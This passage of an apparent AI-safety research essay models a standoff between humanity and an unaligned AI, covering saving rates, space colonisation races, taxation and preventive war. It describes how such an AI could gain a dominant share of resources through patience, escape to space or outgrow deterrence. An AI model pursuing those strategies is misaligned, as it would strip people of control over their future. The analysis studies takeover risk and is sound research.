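People might also save less than they had planned. Wei Dai pointed out that human values can be inconsistent over time, as when someone resolves every year to start saving next year. Suppose one generation puts a tenth of its wealth into the fund and spends the rest, and the next generation spends nine-tenths of the fund. Each could truthfully describe its own spending as a one-time cost, but the human share would fall from 99% to 91%, then to just under 50%, and to 9% after a third such generation (own calculation).

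Wei Dai gave another reason to think that even a single loss could be serious. If people would decide on reflection that the long run deserved more weight, spending nine-tenths of their wealth on the present would be a mistake by their own standards. Christiano replied that he does worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, especially that some will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. That would do more damage than spending the resources, because the unaligned AI would gain whatever they gave up.

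### Selection for patience

In 2013, Christiano took a more hopeful view of long-run competition. He argued that it rewards patience, though many people expect it to reward selfishness. He reasoned that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources, so those who give up more today for the sake of the future gain influence.

This kind of selection has been weak so far. Animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, children share only some of their parents' values, and a foundation that expands has to hire staff with values of their own. Machines that plan far ahead and pass on their goals exactly would remove these obstacles.

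If Christiano is right, the danger comes from unaligned AI with distant goals, because most human preferences concern the near term. Being unaligned is not itself an advantage, since an AI that cares only about being rewarded for its current task might use up its resources on that task and end up with a smaller share of the total.

But some people are much more patient than others, which helps the human side a good deal. The 54-year calculation assumed that everyone reinvests a tenth of their income. If instead the owners of a tenth of human wealth reinvest everything and everyone else reinvests nothing, the average saving rate starts out the same, but the human side's long-run share is about 91%. Even if the patient owners started with only 1% of human wealth, the human side would keep about half (own calculations). Its long-run share depends on its most patient members, as long as nobody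 takes their savings.

Those patient members may not have values that other people would want to prevail. Selection for patience favours a fanatic with a thousand-year plan as much as it favours a philanthropist. A large human share could survive but be held by people whom most of humanity would not have chosen.

Caring about the future also probably doesn't reliably bring influence over it. People who think hard about distant consequences know how uncertain those consequences are, and may hold back from drastic steps that less thoughtful people would take. A politician who cares only about the next election can still change institutions in ways that last a century.

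Finally, patient savers get ahead only if they keep what they save. Wars and spendthrift heirs have broken up many fortunes. A deterrence standoff would prevent war between the two sides, so savings might compound for longer than they ever have.

### Saving when AI can own property

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, by the economist Anton Korinek (2018), models an economy in which AIs own and accumulate resources as people do. Humans and machines both absorb resources and supply labour, and each population grows according to how much it absorbs. Machines can gain resources by force or manipulation, but also within the ordinary rules of property, by being more productive or more patient than humans.

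In this model, it doesn't matter whether the resources an entity absorbs are called consumption or investment. When an economy needs human workers, feeding them is partly an investment, because fed workers produce more. Once machines can do all the work, feeding people no longer adds to output, but powering an AI still does. The same spending on people therefore slows growth more after automation.

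Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once automation stops returns from diminishing, the most determined savers will keep pulling further ahead of everyone else. They expect nearly all wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save most, balance risk against growth roughly as Kelly's rule requires, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. AIs may find such commitments much easier to make than people do. Trammell and Patel are writing about inequality among humans, but an unaligned AI would have all of these advantages except the large starting fortune.

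Automation could also reduce human saving by lowering wages, since most people save out of their pay while they are young. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages, the young save less, and the capital stock shrinks, leaving later generations worse off. It concludes that the conditions for negative growth are probably too unrealistic to hold. Even so, lower wages could reduce saving among people who care as much about the future as before.

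Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes that capital will accumulate endlessly. Capital grows without limit only if its return always exceeds the rate at which machines lose value plus the 3% to 5% a year that savers want in return for delaying spending. Any lasting shortage, of land for instance, could push the return below that level. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner, which raises the return needed. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value each year.

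This is a good argument that growth may stop, but an end to growth would give the human side little protection. Suppose people require a return of 5% to keep their wealth constant and the AI requires only 3%. With logarithmic utility, each owner spends that percentage of their wealth every year. Both earn the same return in a shared market, so the AI's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster whether the return is 30%, 4% or zero. An AI that starts with 1% of total wealth would therefore catch up with people after about 230 years. In an economy that has stopped growing, the less patient side gradually sells its assets to the more patient one. Separate economies would protect the human side better, because a side that saved more would drive down only its own returns.

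A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay objected that AIs, not the heirs of today's rich, will end up owning the capital. The reader cited *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which argues that rapid change creates new kinds of assets and that AIs will know better than people which ones to buy. This objection is weaker in a standoff, where people have capable AI to invest for them, but it would regain some force if people often overruled their AI's advice.

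### Keeping people alive

Trade alone may not pay for human survival. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives the example of horses, whose work was not always worth the hay they needed to live. Korinek reaches a bleak result in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). If machines keep becoming more productive, the value of human labour and the number of humans both tend to zero unless one of three conditions holds:

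- AIs have no property rights.
- AIs have no use for the land, energy and other fixed resources that people live on.
- AIs need something that only human labour can provide.

None of these looks safe in a standoff with an AI that controls its own resources. People would have to live off what they own or what human-serving AI gives them. Korinek suggests guaranteed subsistence incomes, and property that only humans may hold.

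A rough calculation suggests that the human side could keep everyone alive at today's American living standard with little loss of share, but that steadily raising that standard would reduce its share much more. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, notes that human consumption took up about 68% of American output in 2018. If the human side spent 68% of its income in the first year and held spending at that level forever while its wealth earned 10%, its long-run share would fall only from 99% to about 97%. If spending rose by 3% a year, the share would fall to about 74% (own calculations from the formula above).

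However, land could make survival more expensive. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, but expect this to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. If people reserved a tenth of usable land for homes, farms and wild places, they would give up 0.5% of potential income at first, and 10% once land is the only scarce resource (own calculation). This share would then shrink again if industry moved into space.

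An AI that serves people can't save this money by abandoning them, because their lives are much of what it is working for. It also relies on them for instructions. Christiano notes that "do what this human wants" is a simple description only while the human is there to ask. If the person dies, or someone manipulates them, the AI may no longer be able to find out what it should do. Christiano thinks this double role makes humans harder to defend.

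### Limits on means

People also care how their AI gets its resources. They may want it to respect property, ask before building next to someone's house, and avoid cruelty. Christiano accepts that an agent without such scruples could pull ahead. He thinks strong scruples probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. That exception doesn't apply in a standoff, because the majority can't safely attack.

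Deterrence removes some of the advantage an unaligned AI gets from its lack of scruples. Seizing human farms or emptying human bank accounts would risk retaliation, just as an attack would. Having no scruples therefore helps the AI mainly where retaliation is unlikely, such as in how it treats its own territory, unowned land, and the people and digital minds under its control.

Consent takes time as well as money. Suppose both sides would grow at 30% a year without delays, but every new factory on the human side waits a year for permission while the unaligned side builds at once. The earlier equation for waiting times gives the human side a growth rate of 23.7%, and the unaligned side catches up in about 73 years. If both would otherwise grow at 300% a year, the human side grows at only 105%, and the unaligned side catches up in under two and a half years (own calculations). A permit process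 that matters little in today's economy could therefore decide the contest in a very fast one. People could reduce the delay without giving up consent, for example by agreeing in advance on zones where building needs no further permission.

Wei Dai gave a harder example, in which the best way for an AI to gain resources might involve large numbers of "suffering subroutines", parts of a program that do useful work and feel pain while doing it. A human-serving AI might refuse to run them. Wei Dai added that an unaligned AI might choose such a method because the human side would refuse to copy it. Christiano replied that he was unsure whether this was possible.

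Nobody knows whether a program can suffer, let alone whether suffering would make it work better. If pain is only one of several ways to make a digital mind learn, researchers might find an equally good painless method, and the human side would lose only the time it took to find it. If the work can't be done without the suffering, research can't remove the disadvantage, and the human side can keep up only by changing its values or deciding that its share matters more than the suffering. A deliberately cruel method would also have to be nearly as productive as the best humane one, or the AI would slow its own growth without any benefit.

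Uncertainty about which digital minds can suffer could slow the human side's growth. A cautious human side might avoid every method that has some chance of causing suffering, including many that are harmless. Better knowledge of which systems can suffer would then help it grow faster and protect those systems.

Christiano expects such complications to be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he says he is not confident. His view is reasonable for prohibitions that exclude a few methods among many, but less convincing for those that delay every investment or rule out the most productive kind of digital worker.

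### Taxing savers

Christiano suggests that a majority might recover the one-time advantage by taxing savers. If the advantage recurred, the tax would have to be heavy. In the 54-year example, where the AI's wealth grows at 10% and human wealth at 1%, keeping each side's share of wealth steady would require taxing away about 90% of the AI's investment income every year (own calculation, ignoring the small gain to humans from the revenue).

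The kind of tax matters too. Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, does not discourage saving and still leads in the limit to complete concentration of capital. An AI that consumed nothing would never pay it. They also consider forcing the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth, which amounts to a 100% tax on saving above some level. They worry that people would pass off research as spending, and an AI could likewise meet the requirement by "spending" on more copies of itself. The tax would therefore have to fall on capital.

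However, capital can leave a country that taxes it, and it can leave faster in a fast-growing economy. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. They add that new technology may let investors place capital in international waters or in space, where no country collects taxes.

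In a standoff, the human side could not force an unaligned AI to pay taxes, because enforcement ultimately depends on the power to seize property, and trying to seize the AI's data centres would invite retaliation. The human side could still tax what the AI owns in human territory and charge it for chips, energy and materials, but it could not charge more than the AI would lose by doing without them. If the AI grew at 10% a year with trade and 6% without, then even if the human side took all the gains from trade, the AI would outgrow a human side growing at 1% and would draw level in about 95 years instead of 54 (own calculation, with invented growth rates). If the AI could not grow at all without human suppliers, these charges could hold each side's share steady for as long as the suppliers cooperated.

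A tax on all savers might backfire. At the start, humans own 99% of everything, so nearly all the revenue would come from human savers, whose patience is the human side's main protection. If the government gave the money to people who spent it, the human side's growth would fall further. Some human savers might also move their capital into the AI's territory to avoid the tax. Trammell and Patel warn that a haven that attracts enough capital could soon outgrow the countries trying to sanction it, and threaten them.

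The human majority has more control over its own saving. It could put a tenth of its wealth into a common fund, reinvest all the returns, and give everyone an equal stake that nobody may sell. In the earlier example, this would keep the human share at about 91% without the AI's agreement. Trammell and Patel suggest a similar policy, a cap on the rate of spending, but their aim is to stop poorer people from running down the assets that they and their heirs will need. Voters would have to leave the fund alone for generations, even as it grew much larger than everything else they owned.

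## Postponing the cost of human values until expansion ends

The human side could invest nearly all its resources in expansion while there is still territory left to claim, and devote them to human purposes only afterwards. This would protect its share if serving people can wait, and if a long competition for the stars doesn't first weed out everyone who intends to stop expanding one day.

### Burning the cosmic commons

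In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson made the pessimistic case by modelling colonists who spread outward through space with nobody in charge. He calls a place with usable resources, such as a star, an "oasis", and he calls a craft that can start a colony there a "seed".

1. A seed lands at an oasis, and its colony builds up resources.
2. The colony spends them on launching new seeds, some of which break down or hit dust on the way.
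3. The first seed to reach an unclaimed oasis keeps it. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed oases, least of all against seeds moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
4. Slower colonists fall behind, so after many generations only the fastest remain at the frontier.

Let x be the distance from one colony to the next and T the time between landings, so colonists advance at an average speed of x/T. Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to survive. The winning strategy makes x/T as large as possible while keeping N/A at 1 or more. N/A ends up at exactly 1 because if two seeds survived on average, some colonies could launch earlier with fewer seeds, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier.

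This leaves no resources for other purposes. A frontier colony that launched a tenth fewer seeds, to free resources for comfort or art, would have on average 0.9 surviving seeds instead of 1. If its descendants did the same, the line would shrink to about 1/38,000 of its original size in 100 generations (own calculation). Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

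This kind of selection takes many generations. If the fastest colonists start with 1% of the frontier and gain 1% on everyone else in each generation, they hold 1.02% of it after two generations and 99.5% after 1,000 (own calculation). Crossing the galaxy in hops of 100 light-years would take about 1,000 generations. Hanson also assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies act independently and that technology has stopped improving. He doesn't estimate in the paper what fraction of all resources the race would burn. In a later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, he gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

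### Expanding first

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run future, replied with a story of two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast by behaving like Locusts until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turning to what they value.

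The Eudaimonians' probes need to carry only some extra instructions. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI, star maps and a huge technical library, and Shulman supposes that the instructions would enlarge this store by about a billionth. Since the store is a small part of the probe, the extra instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. The instructions could even be a simple order to obey messages that arrive later.

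In an infinite universe, even this handicap would be ruinous, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But Shulman points out that because space is expanding, probes can reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years.

Shulman's argument is very sensitive to the size of the handicap. Suppose the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, spread at steady speeds and keep whatever they reach first. If the Eudaimonians were 1% slower, the Locusts would confine them to a region about 1,000 light-years across. To avoid encirclement within 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would have to keep their handicap below about one part in a billion (own calculations, ignoring the expansion of space and random delays). The argument therefore works only for a side that postpones nearly everything that would slow its expansion.

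Hanson accepted that patient colonists could keep a large part of whatever resources the race to expand didn't consume. They would have to hold a large part of the initial frontier, compete as hard as everyone else, and stop only once they had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect it. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Digital colonists can also compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their goals need not mutate as genes do. But for the human side, building an AI that reliably follows this plan for billions of years is itself an alignment problem.

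Hanson's later chapter partly supports Shulman's view. Competition selects only weakly against colonies that leave a few settlers behind. Those settlers could develop the surrounding region and hold it, because interstellar travel makes conquest a net loss. Long after the frontier had passed, the region's character would depend on which early racers had left settlers there. So the Eudaimonians could start enjoying their oldest territory while the frontier was still moving.

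They would still have to decide how many resources to burn along the way. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith imagines colonists who burn a galaxy to reach the next one about 1% faster. If burning one galaxy gains them more than one other, anyone who wants galaxies will do it, including humans. If it gains only half a galaxy, anyone who wants to use galaxies will refuse. An agent that values expansion for its own sake might still do it, taking half a galaxy from its rivals and ending up with half a galaxy less itself (own example). An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to do that, so this is an advantage of Locusts, not of unaligned AI in general.

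### Racing from the same star

Shulman's two civilizations start in different places, so each is closer than the other to half of the stars. Humans and an unaligned AI would both start from our solar system and want the same stars.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, analyses that kind of race. If a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, their greatest possible speed is

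v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Suppose the human side has 60 units of resources and the AI has 40, and each builds 20 units of probes. The human probes travel at 94% of light speed and the AI's at 87%, so the human probes reach a star 1,000 light-years away about 94 years earlier (own calculation). Sandberg concludes that if each side can see what the other is doing, the richer side wins every target. If the poorer side sends fewer, faster probes to a few choice stars, the richer side can do the same and still arrive first. A small majority at the time of launch could then be worth almost everything.

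Physical limits make the result less extreme. Dust and radiation set a maximum safe speed, and once both sides reach it, extra resources allow more probes, not faster ones. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets. The richer side can launch more of them, but it can't be sure of winning every star. Secrecy also helps the poorer side, which might launch early without being noticed.

Unlike Hanson's model, Sandberg's has few generations, because probes fly straight to distant galaxies, perhaps stopping occasionally to refuel. By his figures, the resources of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes towards each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at about 96% of light speed. Evolution would have little time to favour Locusts, and the race would use up only a tiny part of the resources gained. Sandberg assumes technology close to the limits of physics, including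 the free conversion of matter into energy, whereas Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in one voyage. Which model applies depends largely on whether such voyages are possible.

A group can sometimes reach a distant target sooner by gathering resources nearby before it leaves. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would take 361 years by the same method, but can arrive after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. To win the race, the rival must gather for between seven and 40 years. The richer group could have gathered resources too, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake. Growth close to home can therefore affect who arrives first, so a gap in growth there still matters.

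### Costs that can and cannot wait

The human side can postpone most ordinary spending until expansion ends. Its probes don't need to carry amenities for people, and it can decide later what to do with distant galaxies, as long as it keeps control of them. Sandberg also cites work on the far future suggesting that using resources too early could reduce the value obtained from them by a factor of 10³⁰. People alive now may not want to wait, but the selection for patience described earlier requires only that some of them keep investing.

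Keeping people alive cannot wait until expansion ends, but it takes a shrinking share of total resources as expansion proceeds. Reserving all the sunlight that reaches Earth would use less than a billionth of the sun's output. The share is large only at the beginning, when nearly everything that either side owns is on Earth. The human side would also have to stop its rival from putting solar panels between Earth and the sun.

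The human side has to check that an AI is aligned before launching it, because nobody can recall a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light. If the AI's goals are wrong, the error correction that would have protected good goals will preserve the wrong ones. For probes of a single design, the human side might need to do this check only once. Sandberg's arithmetic shows that the delay need not matter over long distances. If the human side launched ten years after its rival, its probes could still be first to a galaxy two million light-years away by flying about one part in 200,000 faster (own calculation). But it would lose the nearest stars. A rival travelling at 90% of light speed would reach a star 10 light-years away in 11 years, and human probes launched ten years later could not arrive until at least 20 years after the rival's launch.

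While both sides are still building industry in the solar system, the human side has to check the alignment of each new generation of AI, which slows its growth when growth matters most.

Avoiding shared risks can't wait until expansion ends either, since an accident could kill everyone first. The danger remains even when colonies are far apart. Physicists have considered the possibility of vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a different state and the collapse spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that someone could trigger it at about 40%, based on conversations with well-informed people. According to another comment in that discussion, a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want time to reflect, and make it harder to put protections against such disasters in place everywhere.

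Some human values also limit how the expansion itself can be carried out. If the programs that run the probes can suffer, any suffering happens during the expansion, and later happiness doesn't prevent it. Shulman expects this harm to be a small part of the whole, because probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation.

### How far shares can move before the room runs out

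These costs reduce the human share only while there is room to grow. Output within the solar system can grow roughly a billionfold at most, if it is proportional to energy and starts at the level Earth's sunlight could support.

Suppose the human side starts with 99 units and the unaligned side with 1, and that the human growth rate is lower by a fraction p. If the unaligned side multiplies by F before the room runs out, the human side multiplies by F^(1 − p). For a total that grows G-fold, F must satisfy

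99 × F^(1 − p) + F = 100 × G

Growth can continue for much longer if it starts from today's energy use, because humanity uses about 20 terawatts and the sun produces about 20 trillion times as much. The table shows the human share when growth ends in both cases (own calculation, assuming constant growth rates, one common pool of resources and no fighting).

| Human growth rate compared with the rival's | After billionfold growth | After 20-trillionfold growth |
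|---|---|---|
| 1% lower | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| 10% lower | 91% | 77% |
| 25% lower | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| 50% lower | 0.03% | 0.0002% |

These gaps are proportional, so "10% lower" means growing at 27% a year while the rival grows at 30%. The result depends on how many times the total doubles before growth stops, which is about 30 in the first case and 44 in the second, and not on how many years that takes. The unaligned side reaches parity just as growth stops if the human side grows about 19% more slowly in the first case, or 13% in the second.

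Limited room to expand thus makes small handicaps almost harmless but gives little protection against large ones. Under the earlier model of waiting times, a 14-day wait before using each improvement lowers growth of 30% a year by about 1%, and the human side would keep nearly all of its original share through a billionfold expansion. With a 60-day wait and growth of 300% a year, the human side grows 29% more slowly and ends with a share of about 5.5% (own calculations).

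The table assumes constant growth rates, which is probably unrealistic. The human side will keep a larger share than the table shows if its handicap fades as AI gets better at checking AI, and a smaller share if growth speeds up but human approval does not. The shares will also stay fixed after growth ends only if each side keeps its assets, and a less patient side might sell them to a more patient one.

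Exponential growth can't continue on the scale of expansion beyond the solar system. If it did, and total resources grew by another factor of 10²², one for each star Sandberg counts, a human side that kept growing 10% more slowly would end with only about 5% of the total (own calculation). But a civilization that has expanded in all directions at nearly light speed for a million years needs another 260,000 years to double the volume it holds, however productive its factories are. Once both sides are expanding outward, the division of resources depends mainly on when their probes left and how fast they fly. Slower growth hurts the human side mostly before then, by leaving it with less at launch.

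### Claims on space

If ownership lasts, a temporary advantage while resources are being claimed can become permanent. Davidson imagines the United States using a technological lead to reach 90% of world output. Other countries would normally catch up once technology reached its limits. But if the United States had already taken 90% of the solar system, it would keep that share permanently.

He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the new resources. Other countries would see the danger and might resist, although the leader could promise to respect their sovereignty. To estimate how strong the first claimant's advantage would have to be, suppose the two sides divide new resources in the ratio of their existing resources raised to the power m, so that m = 1 means a proportional division. Turning 60% into 90% requires m to be about 5.4 (own calculation).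 With the same m, a human side that claimed space while it held 60% of existing resources would get 90% of the new ones, while one that waited until its share fell to 40% would get about 10%.

A strong first-claimant advantage therefore favours the human side only if it stakes its claims while it is still the larger side.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that such an advantage exists in the solar system. Its example is a race to build a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar panels orbiting the sun. The panels would power the mining of material for more panels, and an array would grow about 80-fold in four years. A rival who started four years late would therefore have to invest $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. Latecomers could also lose sunlight to panels closer to the sun.

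One commenter objected that nobody with the technology would let a rival start a year earlier, since everyone would already be racing to grow. Another, Davidson, suggested that growth on Earth might settle the contest before space mattered.

The human side might hesitate anyway. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that the companies, armies and governments directing human-serving AI may have no mandate to colonise space, or may oppose it. An unaligned AI that escaped to space could then take the resources there. If each side initially invested in proportion to its share, the unaligned side would cancel the human side's 99-to-1 advantage by starting 6.6 doublings earlier (own calculation). That head start would be about 6.6 years if space industry doubled every year, or 6.6 months if it doubled every month.

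In a standoff, a delay that binds only humans lets unaligned AI take the space they leave unclaimed. This complicates a proposal in *How to make the future better* to consider delaying large-scale extraction and settlement to keep options open. Existing rules don't settle the matter. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, fifty nations have signed the Artemis Accords, which set principles for using lunar resources, but Russia and China have not.

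Threats may not secure a fair division either. Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, doubts that a superpower could convincingly threaten mutually destructive war to get half the galaxy. The human side would have the same difficulty if an unaligned AI began mining asteroids.

### Holding what each side has claimed

Claims to resources last only if their owners can defend them. Sandberg treats claimed resources as safe because an owner could destroy them rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss. That wouldn't deter an invader who wanted the resources destroyed. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives about an 80% chance that defenders in space will have the advantage, since attackers must send their forces across enormous distances. The commenter concedes that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge.

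Very fast attackers would give little warning. In an example from *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025), a vessel's signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before the vessel does. But defenders could scatter matter in an attacker's path. A vessel that hits one gram of dust at 96% of light speed releases as much energy as about 58,000 tons of TNT (own calculation).

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if defence is strong enough, the initial owners of star systems could keep them indefinitely. Trade and gifts might change who owns what, but the starting allocation would still shape the result.

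The two sides could agree on how to divide space before either launches. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes treaties that AI systems could enforce if each party could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. If the two sides agreed early to divide space 99 to 1, later changes in how much each controls on Earth would have almost no effect on how much of space each gets.

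The unaligned side would have little reason to accept those terms if it expected to grow faster. In the billionfold example with a 10% gap, it could expect to gain about 9% of the solar system by waiting, so it would probably demand at least that much. To get better terms, the human side would need to offer something that waiting could not provide, such as trade or a lower risk of war.

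## Whether deterrence lasts while shares change

Calculations of how shares drift assume that neither side attacks during the drift, which could last months or centuries. In that time, the side gaining share might become strong enough to attack without fearing retaliation. The side losing share might also decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

### Retaliation by a shrinking side

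Suppose the unaligned side could seize everything the human side owns, but the human side's surviving weapons would then destroy a fixed amount of the attacker's resources. An attacker that cares only about resources would lose more than it gained if that amount is larger than what the human side owns (own derivation). This doesn't depend on the attacker's size, so a human side that owns 10 units and can destroy 20 deters a rival with 1,000 units just as well as one with 100.

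If h is the human share of all resources, retaliation must destroy more than h/(1 − h) of the attacker's resources to deter an attack. That threshold is 43% when the human share is 30%, 11% when it is 10%, and about 1% when it is 1%. It falls because a smaller human side is worth less to conquer. While the human side owns more than half of all resources, the threshold is above 100%, so deterrence has to depend on the attack being likely to fail.

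If an unaligned AI that starts with 1% of resources can deter a human side 99 times its size, then deterrence can't depend much on size, and humans should still be able to deter the AI once they are the smaller side. The two sides aren't equally vulnerable, though, because an AI is immune to plagues and can keep copies of itself in many places.

A fixed force therefore suffices if enough of it would survive a surprise attack and get past the rival's defences. Having many weapons helps a great deal when a single hit would do unacceptable damage. If 100 weapons each have an independent 5% chance of getting through, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one does (own calculation). But a rival that learned to track submarines, or to break into the computers that command the weapons, could disable all of them together. A rival with better technology is therefore probably more dangerous to deterrence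 than one that is merely larger.

A larger side may also be able to build enough defences to stop the other side's weapons. Suppose both sides devote the same fraction of their resources to the contest, and stopping a weapon takes ten times the resources needed to build it. The faster-growing side can then stop every weapon the human side builds once it is ten times as large, which leaves humans with a share of about 9%. If the human side starts at 99% and grows two percentage points a year more slowly, this happens after about 345 years, or 115 years after parity. If stopping a weapon takes no more resources than building one, deterrence fails at parity (own calculations).

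Better defences need not harm the declining side. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names a strong defensive advantage as one of three conditions that could free a society from competitive pressure, along with world government and strong coordination between governments. If small sides can also build good defences, humans could lose share and stay safe. They would be in danger if only the larger side could build them. Assadi gives the historical example of farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers lost share first and then territory, and they had no way to deter conquest.

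### Why the declining side might attack first

Suppose the human side's chance of winning a war always equals its share of resources, and a war destroys a fifth of everything and leaves the rest to the winner. If the human side holds 70% of resources, fighting would leave it with 56% of the original total on average. As its share falls, a war would still leave it with less on average than it already has, so no single year's loss is worth fighting over. It would fight only because of the losses it expects later.

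James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) analyses this motive. Both states would prefer some lasting division of the spoils to a war, but nobody can force the rising state to respect the division once it has grown stronger. The declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it expects no attack. Neither state has to be greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself is more cautious about 1914. He thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing military power made them readier to risk war but did not produce the war by itself.

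Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) reduces a version of the argument to one inequality. Suppose everything the two sides could divide is worth 1 each year. The declining side would win a war with probability p today, but with a smaller probability q from next year on. War destroys a fraction d of all value, and the winner keeps the rest permanently. Each year counts D times as much as the year before, where D is slightly below 1.

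1. If the declining side fights now, it gets p(1 − d) a year on average.
2. If it waits, the most it can have this year is everything, or 1.
3. From next year on, its rival could win (1 − q)(1 − d) a year by fighting and will not settle for less. The declining side can keep at most 1 − (1 − q)(1 − d).
4. This year makes up a fraction 1 − D of the total discounted value, and all later years make up D. Fighting is therefore better than any peaceful division if p(1 − d) exceeds (1 − D) + D × [1 − (1 − q)(1 − d)].

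This rearranges to

(1 − d) × (p + D × (1 − q)) > 1

The left side adds up what each side could take by force at its own strongest moment. If these amounts sum to more than the total, no division satisfies both sides. With p = 0.7, q = 0.3 and D = 0.95, the left side is 1.09 if war destroys 20% of all value and 0.55 if it destroys 60%. The term in the second pair of brackets cannot exceed 2, so if war destroys at least half of all value, the condition can't hold, however fast the decline (own calculations). When weapons are very destructive, a side can therefore lose most of its share without war breaking out.

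The formula assumes that both sides agree on the odds, discount the future equally, value resources in proportion to their amount and mind the destruction. It also gives the declining side the best terms its rival could accept. In Fearon's model the rising side dictates terms, and it leaves the declining side only what a hopeless later war would bring. War is then better than waiting if

(1 − d) × (p − D × q) > 1 − D

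With the same numbers, this is true unless war would destroy at least 88% of everything (own derivation, counting destruction as Powell does). If war would destroy 60%, a peaceful division still exists, but the human side can rely on that division only if it expects to keep some bargaining power after it declines.

### How fast the shift has to be

Most power shifts take more than a year. If the shift takes s years, the rising side's stronger claim comes later, so D in the first inequality becomes D to the power s (own derivation). The table shows how quickly the chance of victory must fall from 70% to 30% for the condition to hold.

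| Yearly discount on the future | If war destroys 10% | If war destroys 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | within 10 years | within 5 years |
| 1% | within 53 years | within 24 years |
| 0.1% | within 532 years | within 241 years |

If the chance of winning equals the share of resources, a growth gap of two percentage points a year takes 85 years to produce this shift. A war that destroyed 20% would then be tempting only to a side that discounted the future by less than about 0.3% a year. With a gap of 30 points, the shift takes under six years, and the war would be tempting to any side with a discount rate below about 4% (own calculations).

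Patience therefore makes preventive war more likely. Krainin (2015) likewise finds that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause war, sometimes only after a delay. People who worry about shares shifting over centuries barely discount the future, so caring about the distant future makes a small growth gap matter to them and also gives them a reason to fight over it.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same theory to AI and expects several of the usual causes of war to be unusually strong. AI abilities may jump suddenly as systems grow, or improve faster and faster as AI improves itself. They are also hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. If each side believed it had a 60% chance of victory, the smallest shares they would accept instead of war would add up to more than the total whenever war destroyed less than about 17% of it (own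 calculation), even with no shift in power.

A state may also attack because it can't afford armed peace forever. Powell points out that most models of war treat deterrence as free. In a 1953 letter, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote that if the cost of deterrence continued indefinitely, it might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

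Suppose a human side with 60% of all resources must spend a quarter of them on deterrence, which leaves it 45% to use. Suppose also that it has a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, and that the winner would take the rest and no longer need deterrence. War would then leave the human side with 56% on average, so it would prefer war to peace, though it would prefer peace if deterrence took no resources (own example). A declining side that must spend a growing share of its income on deterrence also invests less, so it declines faster.

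### Two rivalries between nuclear powers

The Cold War and the rise of China are the closest historical tests, because in both cases shares of output shifted while the two states could destroy each other's cities. The rounded figures below follow the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the Cold War and World Bank data at market exchange rates for China.

| Rivalry with the United States | Rival's yearly growth | American yearly growth | Rival's share of the two countries' output |
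|---|---|---|---|
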